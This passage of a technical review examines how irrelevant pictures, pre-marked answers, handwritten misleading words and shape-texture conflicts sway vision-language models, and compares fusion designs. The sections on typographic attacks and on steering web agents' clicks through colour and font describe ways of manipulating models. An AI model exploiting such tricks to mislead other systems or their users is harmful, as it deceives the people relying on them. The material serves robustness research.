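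Llama 3.2 has a clearer lead when measured by log-probabilities. Subtracting $F$ for the misleading image from $F$ for the guiding image removes the noise baseline. For Llama 3.2, the correct answer to a factual question was about 3.4 times as probable with the guiding image as with the misleading one, compared with 1.7 times for Qwen2.5-VL. On sentiment, the ratios were 1.6 for Llama 3.2 and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-VL.

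The evidence that Llama 3.2 is *more* susceptible than Qwen2.5-VL is therefore mixed, but the evidence that it responds to the content of images is much stronger. Swapping one emoji for another changed its accuracy by 15 points, whereas swapping images of selfish people for images of kind people had changed its defection rate by 0.05 points.

### Answers marked in advance

In *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models* (August 2024), Lim and Lee tested four models that newer ones have since replaced. They turned multiple-choice questions into images and marked one answer, as if someone had already filled in the form. The questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, and Social IQa, a test of everyday social understanding with three. The social questions had two layouts, one resembling a web page with a light blue highlight and the other with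 a filled-in bubble and a yellow highlight.

The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose an option when it was marked, averaged over the options.

| Model | MMLU | Social, web page | Social, yellow highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.9 | 31.9 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 12.8 | 9.3 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −0.2 | Not reported | Not reported |

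Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers shifted towards the marked option in every layout, by 30 to 45 points on MMLU depending on which option was marked. When option C was marked, the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 50%.

On MMLU and the web page, Claude Haiku looks about as resistant as GPT-4o mini, but with the yellow highlight it was the most affected of the three models tested on that version. When option C was marked in yellow, Claude chose it every time, so its 44% accuracy was the share of questions whose correct answer was C. All of Claude's published percentages are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions. Chance could then explain a 5-point shift, but not a 50-point one.

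Lim and Lee describe LLaVA-1.5 as one of the two most resilient models. Marking an option changed how often the model chose it by less than 2 points. But its accuracy was only about 50%, the lowest of the four models. Guessing would give 25%, so it could evidently read some of the text. Nobody tested whether it could tell which option was marked. The LLaVA models in the colour experiment by Ide and colleagues also responded little to colour and were bad at reading text in images.

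Whichever option Lim and Lee marked, LLaVA's token probability rose the most for D, except that C tied with D when the mark was on A. The mark therefore affected the model, but the effect did not depend on the mark's position. LLaVA may have detected that the image had changed without connecting the mark to the option beside it.

Following a mark is not always a mistake, since a filled-in bubble on a form normally records somebody's answer. A model might treat it as a hint or as the choice the user wants confirmed. Lim and Lee also doubled the font size of one option, which doesn't suggest that anyone chose it. GPT-4o mini's probabilities still shifted towards the enlarged option, so prominence alone seems to have an effect.

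*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), which presented written evidence as an image, separates colour from prominence more directly. Making all the text red, or the whole background yellow, had little effect on whether models followed the evidence. Using the same colours only on the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

### Rankings in tests from 2026

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked five models from different families to rate, from 1 to 7, how easily a word calls up a mental image. The rating concerns the word in general, so an attached picture should not change it. The table shows how far the models' ratings typically were from human ratings for 1,023 words that people find hard to picture.

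| Model | No image | White image | Photo for another word | Photo retrieved for the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.91 | 2.67 |
| InternVL3 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.93 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.03 | 2.63 | 2.96 | 3.07 |
| Pixtral | 2.68 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.53 | 2.34 |

Compared with no image, the retrieved photograph raised every model's error except Pixtral's. Compared with a white image, it raised Pixtral's error the most, more than doubling it. Pixtral also had a large presence effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The photograph comparisons measure error, though, and a model's ratings can change a good deal without its average error changing.

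Adding an image increased LLaVA-1.5's error more than any other model's on this task, but barely changed it when Jiang and colleagues asked for ratings of how concrete a word is. On that task, its error was 1.377 without an image and between 1.356 and 1.358 with every type of image. Such uniform errors would make sense if LLaVA gave nearly every word the same rating. Fifty people who rated a sample of the words for imagery, with either a white image or a photograph, showed no comparable loss of accuracy.

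*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports similar variation between models. A photograph from another question lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy by 8.6 points relative to text alone, while noise raised it by 2.0. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, with half a billion parameters, lost 2.9 points with the photograph and 7.6 with noise. Poor perception doesn't explain these differences, because in all 13 models a simple classifier could identify the irrelevant photograph's category from the connector's output 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. However, the questions in that test ask about an image, so a model that answered from the wrong photograph was partly doing what the question asked.

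For web agents, which choose what to click from screenshots, the ranking depends on which visual feature changes. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of one item on copies of five real websites without altering its text. The 48 variants differed in features such as the item's background colour, font, size and position. For OpenAI's computer-using agent, the five most effective changes were all background colours, with orange raising the item's share of clicks from 36% to 50%. For UI-TARS, an open model, all five were changes of font or font size, and the largest font raised the share from 26% to 41%. The most effective change was a larger card for Qwen3-VL-8B and a green background for GLM-4.1V. Picking the best of 48 variants exaggerates the size of each effect, but chance is unlikely to explain why the top five were all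 colours for one agent and all font changes for another.

Newer models can also behave very differently from their predecessors. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced the image for a question with a blank one. They counted cases in which a model's internal probabilities reflected the missing image but the model made up an answer anyway. This happened in 34% of cases for Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and 26% for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion. The larger versions did worse, at 48% and 40%. In the newer Qwen3-VL, the problem almost disappeared.

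### Which differences between the tests could explain the reversals?

The tests differ in how the image relates to the task, how hard the task is, and how the experimenters record the answer.

| Test | Link between image and task | Accuracy without the added picture or mark | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with pictures of people | None stated | No correct answer | Letter the model writes |
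| Sentiment with emoji | None stated, but both are positive or negative | 86–92% | More probable of two words |
| Factual questions with photographs | Some pictures may contain evidence | 49–65% | Most probable candidate |
| Marked answers | The image contains the question | 50–87% | Letter the model writes |

**Image relevance** is the most plausible explanation for Llama 3.2's reversal. A smiling emoji suggests the word "positive", one of the two possible answers. A picture of a kind person affects the model's choice in the prisoner's dilemma only if the model connects kindness with cooperation, and cooperation with the letter C. Llama 3.2 may connect the emoji with the word but not the picture with the letter. It may also have failed to recognise the behaviour in Ong's pictures, since nobody checked whether it could.

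Extra images can lower a model's accuracy even when it correctly identifies the one it needs. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Back to the Question*, where they gave three open models several images at once.

**Task difficulty** matters because the same change in a model's scores has a larger effect when two answers are about equally likely. Lowering an answer's score by one unit reduces its probability from 50% to 27%, but from 95% only to 87%. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the sentiment task was too easy to produce consistent priming. Their accuracy figures don't fit this well, because the largest shift in the experiment was Phi-3.5's on sentiment, where it scored 91% without an image. Difficulty also can't explain why the content of Ong's pictures didn't affect Llama 3.2. It defected about 79% of the time with them, so that rate could have risen or fallen substantially.

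The visual design must explain Claude Haiku's results on the social questions, because difficulty and answer format do not. The model answered the same type of question in both layouts and scored 75% and 76% when nothing was marked. However, the two layouts differ in more than the colour of the highlight.

**Answer format** can hide a difference between models or create one. *Seeing without Looking* added an "unknown" option to questions about images. When noise covered most of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B never did. Without that option, both models would have had to guess, which would have hidden the difference. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reworded open questions about images as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and found that the wording changed how much attention models from five families gave to the image. Format could also account for part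 of Llama 3.2's reversal, because the model wrote its own answer in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the sentiment test compared two words that it was very unlikely to write.

The same models could take both tests with the pictures swapped, so that emoji accompany the prisoner's dilemma and pictures of kind or selfish people accompany the sentences. If Llama 3.2 responded to the emoji in both tasks, the choice of picture would be the likely cause. If it responded to both sets of pictures but only in the sentiment task, the cause would be the task or how answers are recorded.

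## Misleading words, shapes and textures: what carries over from the vision encoder

The vision encoder could explain why a picture sways one model more than another, because everything the language model receives about the picture passes through it. The prisoner's dilemma and the sentiment test can't isolate the encoder's effect, since an encoder alone can't choose a move or answer a question. But a dual encoder can score whether a photograph matches "clock" better than "taxi", so researchers have run this kind of test first on the encoder and then on a complete model built around it. They used pictures with misleading words written in them and pictures of objects whose shape and texture conflict. The encoder's score predicts the complete model's behavior poorly for misleading words and somewhat better for shape and texture.

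### A clock beside the word "taxi"

A *typographic attack* puts misleading text into a picture. Goh and colleagues first described the problem in 2021. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts that a handwritten label was enough to make CLIP classify an object as whatever the label named. The *inheritance hypothesis* is that vision-language models built on CLIP inherit this weakness.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,162 photographs of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. It also includes two edited versions of each photograph. One covers the handwriting with the note's colour, leaving the note blank, and the other replaces the handwriting with the same word in a computer font.

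Each test offers only two answers, the object and the written word. A dual encoder's answer is whichever text is more similar to the image, while a complete model answers a multiple-choice question. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. If the writing only confused a model, its accuracy would fall towards 50% but not below, so a score well under 50% means that the model is following the word's meaning instead of identifying the object.

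Across 99 dual encoders, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and the computer font by 36. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. For a typical encoder, the two kinds of writing had the same result on about 85% of the photographs, which suggests that findings from the many experiments that use only printed text largely apply to handwriting too.

### What makes an encoder easy to mislead

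The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several versions of one encoder, ViT-B/16, a "base"-size vision transformer that cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide. The open-source OpenCLIP team trained all of them except OpenAI's.

| Training data | Image-text pairs seen (billions) | Blank note | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Not listed | 97.6 | 39.7 |
| DataComp, extra-large | 13 | 99.1 | 68.4 |
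| LAION-2B | 34 | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 1 | 98.5 | 71.2 |
| DataComp, large | 1 | 98.2 | 80.1 |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| CommonPool, filtered by caption words | 1 | 98.4 | 91.8 |

The encoders score almost equally well when the note is blank, but their scores range from 39.7% to 91.8% when it carries a misleading word. Without OpenAI's model, which OpenAI may also have trained differently, the range is 68.4% to 91.8%.

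Part of the remaining difference comes from the amount of training. Of the two encoders in the table trained on DataComp, the one trained on 13 times as many pairs scored 12 points lower. The contrast is sharper for ViT-B/32, an encoder of the same size with patches 32 pixels wide. After 128 million DataComp pairs, it scored 90% with the blank note and 91% with the misleading word. After 13 billion pairs, it scored 99% with the blank note and 79% with the word. The word probably didn't lower the score of the version trained on fewer pairs because that version had not learned to read.

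The choice of data also matters when the amount of training is the same. Among the CommonPool encoders, the one most easily misled learned from image-caption pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models had rated as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filter passed on that model's weakness. That seems plausible, because a CLIP model that responds to written words would give a high score to any picture containing the words of its own caption. The filter would keep many such pictures, and the new encoder would learn from them to rely on writing.

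SigLIP encoders seem to resist misleading words better than CLIP encoders. Those trained on Google's WebLI data scored between 81% and 90% with the misleading word, but the test included no CLIP encoder trained on WebLI, so the advantage could come from the data. Among encoders trained on the same dataset, two SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8% and two CLIP encoders 69.0%. Almost all of this gap comes from the larger pair, where SigLIP scored 73.9% and CLIP 61.4%. In the smaller pair, SigLIP scored 77.7% and CLIP 76.7%, and SigLIP lost slightly more relative to the blank note. Two pairs are too few to show that the SigLIP loss function itself protects an encoder.

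Westerhoff and colleagues also report that smaller patches make encoders more susceptible. But the encoders they compare with 14-pixel patches are all larger than those with 16- or 32-pixel patches, so patch size and model size change together. Their full results allow a better comparison because they include base-size encoders with two patch sizes for each of six training sets. The table shows accuracy when the misleading word is present.

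| Training data | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 60.8 | 39.7 |
| MetaCLIP, full | 79.9 | 60.8 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| DataComp, extra-large | 79.3 | 68.4 |
| LAION-2B | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| LAION-400M | 63.5 | 68.9 |

Larger patches helped in five of the six cases, by 5 to 21 points. A likely reason is that handwriting is harder to make out when each patch covers four times the area. For LAION-400M, larger patches hurt, and the reason isn't clear from the published figures.

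Patch size also accounts for most of the gap between OpenAI's vision transformers, which averaged 43.6%, and its older convolutional encoders, which averaged 35.8%. Without the one transformer that has 32-pixel patches, the transformer average falls to 37.9%.

### The parts of the encoder that read

An encoder's attention layers contain many *heads*, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the image. CLIP's vision transformers also have a *class token*, an extra position whose final vector summarises the whole picture, and a dual encoder compares this summary with the text. According to *Not What You Asked For*, researchers have traced the weakness to specialised heads in the later layers that pass information about written words to the class token.

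Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, look for such heads without labelled examples. They choose a random direction in a head's output space and measure how strongly each patch $j$ points in that direction, which gives a number $V_j$. If position $i$ gives patch $j$ a share $A_{ij}$ of its attention, the head's output at position $i$ has strength $F_i = \sum_j A_{ij}V_j$ in that direction. Raising the attention score $s_{ij}$ slightly changes this strength at the rate

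$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(V_j - F_i)$$

Suppose one patch receives half of the attention and has $V_j = 2$, while all the others have 0. Then $F_i = 1$, and the value for that patch is $0.5 \times (2 - 1) = 0.5$. The value is large when the head attends to a patch that carries more of the chosen direction than the average. Most random directions show no useful pattern, but for some, the large values fall on the patches that contain the added word, which identifies the head as one that reads text.

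Liu and colleagues then disabled the reading heads they had found. For image classification, they made the class token attend only to itself in those heads, a method from *Dyslexify* (2025). Vision-language models usually use all the patch vectors instead of a class token, so in those models they set the heads' entire output to zero. Several vision-language models then answered substantially more questions correctly about pictures containing misleading text.

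This is good evidence that the weakness passes through the encoder, because the language model stayed the same. It doesn't show that an encoder's weakness determines the complete model's, since removing the ability to read would protect any model from misleading words. A related paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), reports improvements of up to 46.9% under attack across five CLIP variants, with a loss of at most 1% in general image perception.

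### One encoder, several language models

All the LLaVA models in *SCAM* use the same OpenAI encoder, a ViT-L/14 for images 336 pixels wide, so comparing them directly tests whether a complete model inherits its encoder's weakness. If the models simply inherited it, they would all score about the same on images containing the misleading word.

| Model | Blank note | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|
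| OpenAI's encoder alone | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 |

Their scores range from 39.5% to 84.9%. The largest model loses only 14 points to the misleading word, although its encoder alone loses 65.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. Their results support the idea that the language model compensates, but they don't show that its size is the cause. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters perform about equally well, and the one with 34 billion uses a language model from a different family. LLaVA-Llama-3 belongs to a different release from version 1.6, which brought higher image resolution and better training data. Either change might account for the gap between the two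 small models.

The Gemma 3 models show a similar jump at the largest size, scoring 58.1% at 4 billion parameters, 52.0% at 12 billion and 81.7% at 27 billion. Google built all three around the same SigLIP encoder, and encoders of that type did well on their own. The losses of 39 and 47 points in the two smaller models therefore don't fit Westerhoff and colleagues' suggestion that the weaker models suffer mainly from weak encoders.

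On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, the strongest LLaVA model, which has a 34-billion-parameter language model, scored 69.3%, compared with 63.8% for a version with 7 billion. Its robustness therefore does not come from an inability to read. However, Westerhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Kimura and colleagues in which the models that read better were easier to mislead.

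Among the other models, the misleading word lowered GPT-4o's score by 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 8. It lowered the score of Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters by 28, so the Llama family was not resilient here either. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors.

### A sturdier encoder that didn't help

Westerhoff and colleagues also tried the opposite experiment, changing the encoder but keeping the language model (Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters). They trained LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIPA encoder, which has essentially the same architecture as OpenAI's but was trained on different data in a different way. LLaVA's own training data and procedure stayed the same.

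| Encoder | Encoder alone, misleading word | LLaVA, blank note | LLaVA, misleading word | LLaVA's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33.9 | 97.2 | 54.7 | 42.5 points |
| CLIPA | 74.8 | 89.7 | 45.5 | 44.2 points |

By itself, the CLIPA encoder was right more than twice as often as OpenAI's when the word was misleading. This advantage disappeared inside LLaVA, where the misleading word lowered accuracy by about the same amount with either encoder. LLaVA with the CLIPA encoder did worse even when the note was blank, and it also scored lower on general benchmarks.

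One possible explanation is that the test of the encoder alone uses a single summary vector, whereas LLaVA receives the patch vectors. Information about the word could be weak in CLIPA's summary vector but strong in the vectors for the patches where the word appears. The 74.8% would then be a poor measure of what reaches the language model. One way to check would be to measure how easily a small classifier can recover the word from each encoder's patch vectors.

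The new combination may also have been badly trained, because Westerhoff and colleagues followed LLaVA's original training procedure closely and did not tune its settings for the new encoder. The lower score with blank notes suggests that the language model was using less of the information in the images overall. The experiment shows that an encoder's robustness doesn't always carry over, but it tested only one small language model and two encoders, so robustness may still carry over with other combinations. Westerhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Malik and colleagues in which an encoder trained to withstand adversarial attacks made LLaVA more robust to several kinds of attack, including misleading text.

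### The object is still in the vectors

A misled model may have received no usable information about the object, or it may have received it and followed the word anyway. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024). They printed misleading words on 1,570 pictures and asked about objects, colours, numbers and everyday reasoning. LLaVA-1.5 answered 87.3% of the questions correctly without the words and 45.2% with them, a drop of 42.1 points (the published table gives 42.3).

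Cheng and colleagues then changed only the prompt. Asking the model to focus on visual aspects such as colours and shapes reduced the gap to 31.6 points. Asking it to write a detailed description before answering reduced the gap to 19.7, and asking for a second, closer look reduced it to 18.2. With this last prompt, the model was right 74.0% of the time despite the misleading words. LLaVA's encoder doesn't receive the prompt, so it produced the same vectors for a given image each time. Those vectors must have contained enough information about the picture to answer many of the questions the model had got wrong.

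This is also partly true of CLIP itself. For an image of a cat with "dog" written on it, the usual test offers only "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog", and both are partly right. Cheng and colleagues added longer options that mention the written word, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". Accuracy under attack improved by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. Because the added options reveal the attack, these results show what the encoder represents, not how it would perform in normal use.

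Simply warning a model seems to be much less effective than having it describe the image first. A description adds the object's name to the text from which the model produces its answer, which can counteract the word written in the picture. When Westerhoff and colleagues told their models not to let typographic attacks fool them, susceptibility hardly changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, an instruction to ignore the image also did little for Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, whereas step-by-step reasoning helped both. However, Cheng and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore the typography brought a further improvement when combined with their fuller prompts.

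### Shape against texture

The shape and texture of an object in a picture can also suggest different answers. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People choose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs.

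The test has 1,200 such pictures and 16 possible answers. *Cue accuracy* is the share of answers that name either the shape or the texture, and *shape bias* is the share of those answers that name the shape:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

LLaVA-NeXT 7B, for example, named the shape in about 587 pictures, the texture in 404 and neither in 209. It named one of the two in 83% of pictures (its cue accuracy), and the shape in 59% of those (its shape bias). Shape and texture both count as correct answers, so shape bias measures a preference.

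The table compares the shape bias of the complete models with that of their encoders. All of the models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Encoder | Encoder alone | Complete models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 59.8% | 56.0% to 64.1% (eight LLaVA-type models) |
| EVA-01-CLIP | 66.4% | 68.2% and 73.8% (two InstructBLIP models) |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 62.5% | 52.9% (Emu2-Chat) |

The eight models with OpenAI's encoder all stay within about 4 points of the encoder's own preference for shape over texture. Only four of the 11 models in the table differ from their encoders by a statistically significant amount, two towards shape and two towards texture. On misleading words, however, four LLaVA models with OpenAI's encoder were spread over 45 points.

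Gavrikov and colleagues emphasise that vision-language models favour shape more than vision encoders do, which is true when the encoders were trained only to classify images. Compared with their own encoders, though, five of the 11 models favoured shape more and six favoured texture more.

The inheritance hypothesis therefore does better here, but the test is fairly weak because the three encoders differ by less than 7 points. CLIP encoders built on convolutional networks have a shape bias of only 20% to 25%. A vision-language model with one of those encoders would be a stronger test, since it should strongly favour texture if the hypothesis is right.

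A model and its encoder can also have similar totals but answer differently on individual pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues measured how often the two both chose the shape or both failed to, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The values ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. For the model with a kappa of 0.79, chance agreement would be about 50%, so actual agreement was about $0.5 + 0.79 \times 0.5 \approx 0.9$. That model and its encoder disagreed on roughly one picture in ten, and the model with the lowest kappa disagreed with its encoder on about one in four. Gavrikov and colleagues take the highest kappa to mean that at least 20% of decisions could differ, but kappa isn't a percentage of decisions.

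Neither the size of the language model nor its training had much effect on the preference between shape and texture. LLaVA-NeXT has a shape bias of 59%, 57% and 56% at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Preference tuning barely changed the shape bias of two LLaVA models. Gavrikov and colleagues also compared LLaVA-1.5 before and after the stage that trains the language model, using captions because the earlier version couldn't follow the multiple-choice instructions. The shape bias was 61.8% before and 61.4% after, while the share of captions naming exactly one of the 16 objects rose from 54% to 74%. This instruction tuning seems to have made the model more likely to name a single object without much changing whether it chose by shape or texture.

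### Which information is there, and which the model uses

When answering multiple-choice questions, three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined gave almost all of the probability to one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options in only 18% of cases, so the losing cue usually didn't come second. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the language model turns a flexible representation into a one-sided decision. Extreme probabilities alone don't prove this, because the encoder's vectors could already strongly favour one cue in each picture.

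Changing the prompt is more informative, for the same reason as in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Prompts that another language model had written and refined moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 from 68% to as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Information about texture was evidently available to the language model, which used it more when the prompt asked for it. Because the prompts were optimised on the test pictures, the results show that such steering is possible, but not how well it would work on new pictures. Instructions have a similar effect on people, who still chose the shape about 70% of the time when told to ignore it.

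Editing the picture had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt. When Gavrikov and colleagues cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but preserves textures, LLaVA-NeXT's shape bias fell to 8%. Adding noise, which obscures textures, raised it to 90%. No prompt came close to either figure, though both edits also reduced accuracy.

The encoder limits which information about a picture is available and affects how prominent each part is. A word the encoder can't resolve won't mislead the model, and no prompt can recover a texture that the encoder's vectors omit. When the vectors contain both the clock and the word "taxi", which one determines the answer depends on the connector, the language model, their training and the prompt. That would explain why models with the same encoder can differ so much on misleading words.

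Preferences can also arise without any contribution from the encoder. *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) gave versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o examples of made-up categories, either as photographs of toy shapes or as written descriptions. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. The answer shows whether the model goes by shape (dax) or colour (fep).

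On average, the models preferred shape even with written descriptions, where the vision encoder plays no part. In these descriptions, the feature mentioned first had more influence. Photographs usually strengthened the preference for shape. However, when the models had to pick the odd one out of a group, Claude preferred shape more strongly with text than with photographs. GPT-4o did too, but the difference was statistically uncertain. The language model thus seems to have its own preferences, which the input format and the task can strengthen or weaken. Allen and colleagues didn't vary the encoder, so their results can't show how much of the difference between photographs and text comes from it.

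Separating the two contributions properly requires combining many encoders with several language models each. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) compares encoders while keeping one language model, Qwen3-4B, fixed. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combines 70 encoders with each of three language models, making 210 models. SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP encoders are consistently near the top, but the best encoder depends on the language model.

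Both comparisons measure ordinary benchmark accuracy, not susceptibility. Testing the 210 models on the sticky-note photographs would show how much of the variation in susceptibility comes from the encoder, how much from the language model, and how much from the particular combination. It would also show whether the failed CLIPA swap was typical or specific to that pairing.

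## Cross-attention and token insertion compared under the same training

Models built around the same encoder can respond very differently to misleading words, so part of the difference must arise after the encoder. The next step joins the image and text. Llama 3.2, whose choices in the prisoner's dilemma did not depend on what the pictures showed, uses cross-attention for this step, whereas most other models use token insertion, so its fusion method might explain that result. Two teams trained both designs on the same data and found only small differences in ability once they also trained the language model, but neither measured visual bias. Tests of finished models give little support to the idea that cross-attention protects a model from irrelevant pictures.

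### What each method lets the image do

Both methods use attention, which lets a text position gather information from other positions. The text position produces a query vector, and each position it reads from supplies a key vector and a value vector. Each key gets a score $s$, which is higher the more closely the key matches the query. A *softmax* converts the scores into weights proportional to $e^s$ that add up to 1, and the text position receives the weighted average of the values.

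In token insertion, image and text positions share one softmax. Kuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models*, show that its output splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{output} = \alpha\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{image}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{\text{image}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{\text{image}} e^{s_i} + \sum_{\text{text}} e^{s_j}}$$

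The vector $\mathbf{a}_{\text{image}}$ is what the text position would receive if it could attend only to the image, and $\mathbf{a}_{\text{text}}$ is what it would receive if it could attend only to the text. Increasing the image's weight reduces the text's weight by the same amount.

Suppose an image has 729 tokens and a question has 20. If all the attention scores are equal, the image gets 729/749 of the attention weight, or 97%. If every image score is 5 units below every text score, the image gets 20%. Doubling the number of image tokens at those low scores raises its share to 33%. An image can therefore take weight from the text just by having more tokens. This dilution doesn't explain why a blank canvas made Qwen3-VL refuse more requests, though, because filler text of the same length didn't increase refusals.

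Cross-attention uses a separate softmax for the image. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, describe the usual form, in which the model adds the result to that of the text:

$$\text{output} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{text}} + \mathbf{c}_{\text{image}}$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_{\text{image}}$ is also a weighted average of image values, but the added layers calculate it with their own parameters. The text part keeps its full weight no matter how large the image is. But the image weights also add up to 1, even if nothing in the picture is relevant to the text. In the example with low scores, token insertion cuts the image part to 20%, while cross-attention doesn't cut it. The image's contribution will be small only if the added layers have learned to make it small or a *gate* reduces it.

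A gate is a number that multiplies the image's contribution. *LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) starts this number at zero so that the image enters a frozen language model gradually during training. With a gate of zero, every picture produces the same answer, and with a gate of 0.1, a tenth of the visual signal gets through. A fixed gate applies equally to all pictures, so it can't shut out distracting ones without shutting out useful ones too.

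The gate in Ye, Xu and colleagues' *mPLUG-Owl3* (2024), a model from Alibaba, varies with the text:

$$g = \text{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a}_{\text{text}}), \qquad \text{output} = g\,\mathbf{c}_{\text{image}} + (1-g)\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{text}}$$

The sigmoid function keeps $g$ between 0 and 1. When $g$ is near 0, the text part passes through almost unchanged, and when it is near 1, the image part replaces it. Image and text compete here as in token insertion, but $g$ depends on the text position's own vector instead of on how well the image matches that vector. In principle, such a gate could learn to keep $g$ near 0 whenever a question doesn't require the image.

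The methods also differ in whether the language model updates the image vectors. In token insertion, every layer of the language model updates them along with the text vectors. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* reports that in a frozen language model, the connector's output starts nearly at right angles to the text vectors and merges with them over successive layers. In cross-attention, the image vectors stay as the encoder produced them, and each added layer only computes new keys and values from them.

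The image changes the text vectors in both designs. Cross-attention keeps the image out of the input sequence, but once a cross-attention layer adds image information to a text vector, all later layers work with the altered vector. Attention among text positions therefore also depends on the image.

### Idefics2: the winner depends on what is frozen

When Laurençon and colleagues developed Idefics2 in 2024, they compared cross-attention and token insertion, training each version for 6,000 steps on the same amount of data. They scored each version by its average on four benchmarks, which cover general questions about images, reading text, questions that need outside knowledge, and captions. Each prompt included four worked examples.

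| Vision encoder and language model | Cross-attention | Token insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Adapted with LoRA | 67.3 | 69.5 |

With both pretrained parts frozen, cross-attention scored 6.4 points higher than token insertion, but it also had about 2 billion parameters to train, compared with 0.7 billion. Its added layers can learn to handle image vectors throughout the language model. With token insertion, only the connector can learn, and it has to produce vectors that the frozen layers can already use.

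Laurençon and colleagues then tried to train all the parameters, but training with token insertion became unstable. They used *LoRA* instead, which leaves the original weights in place and learns a small correction to them. This raised the score by 9.2 points for token insertion but only 0.6 for cross-attention. (The paper's text gives the larger gain as 12.9 points, which does not match its table.) LoRA adapted the encoder as well as the language model, so the experiment can't show which of the two needed to change.

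A model can get good results without added cross-attention layers even when its language model is frozen. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* reports that its frozen model, with 743 billion parameters, scored 71.4% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. The benchmarks differ from those used for Idefics2, so the scores aren't comparable, but the disadvantage that Laurençon and colleagues found may be specific to smaller models or short training.

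### CASA: five differences and a small gap

In December 2025, Böhle and colleagues identified five differences between cross-attention and token insertion. They then built versions of cross-attention that each removed one difference, to see how much it mattered.

| Difference | Cross-attention | Token insertion | Result of making cross-attention more like token insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Separate for the image | Shared with the text | Slightly lower scores |
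| Softmax | Image only | Image and text together | Almost no change on average |
| Attention layers | Added to the existing ones | None added | Average fell from 68.1 to 66.4 |
| Image vectors | Fixed | Updated in every layer | Average rose from 54.7 to 56.0 in a smaller experiment |
| Earlier images | Text reads only the latest image | Text reads all images | Matters only with several images or video |

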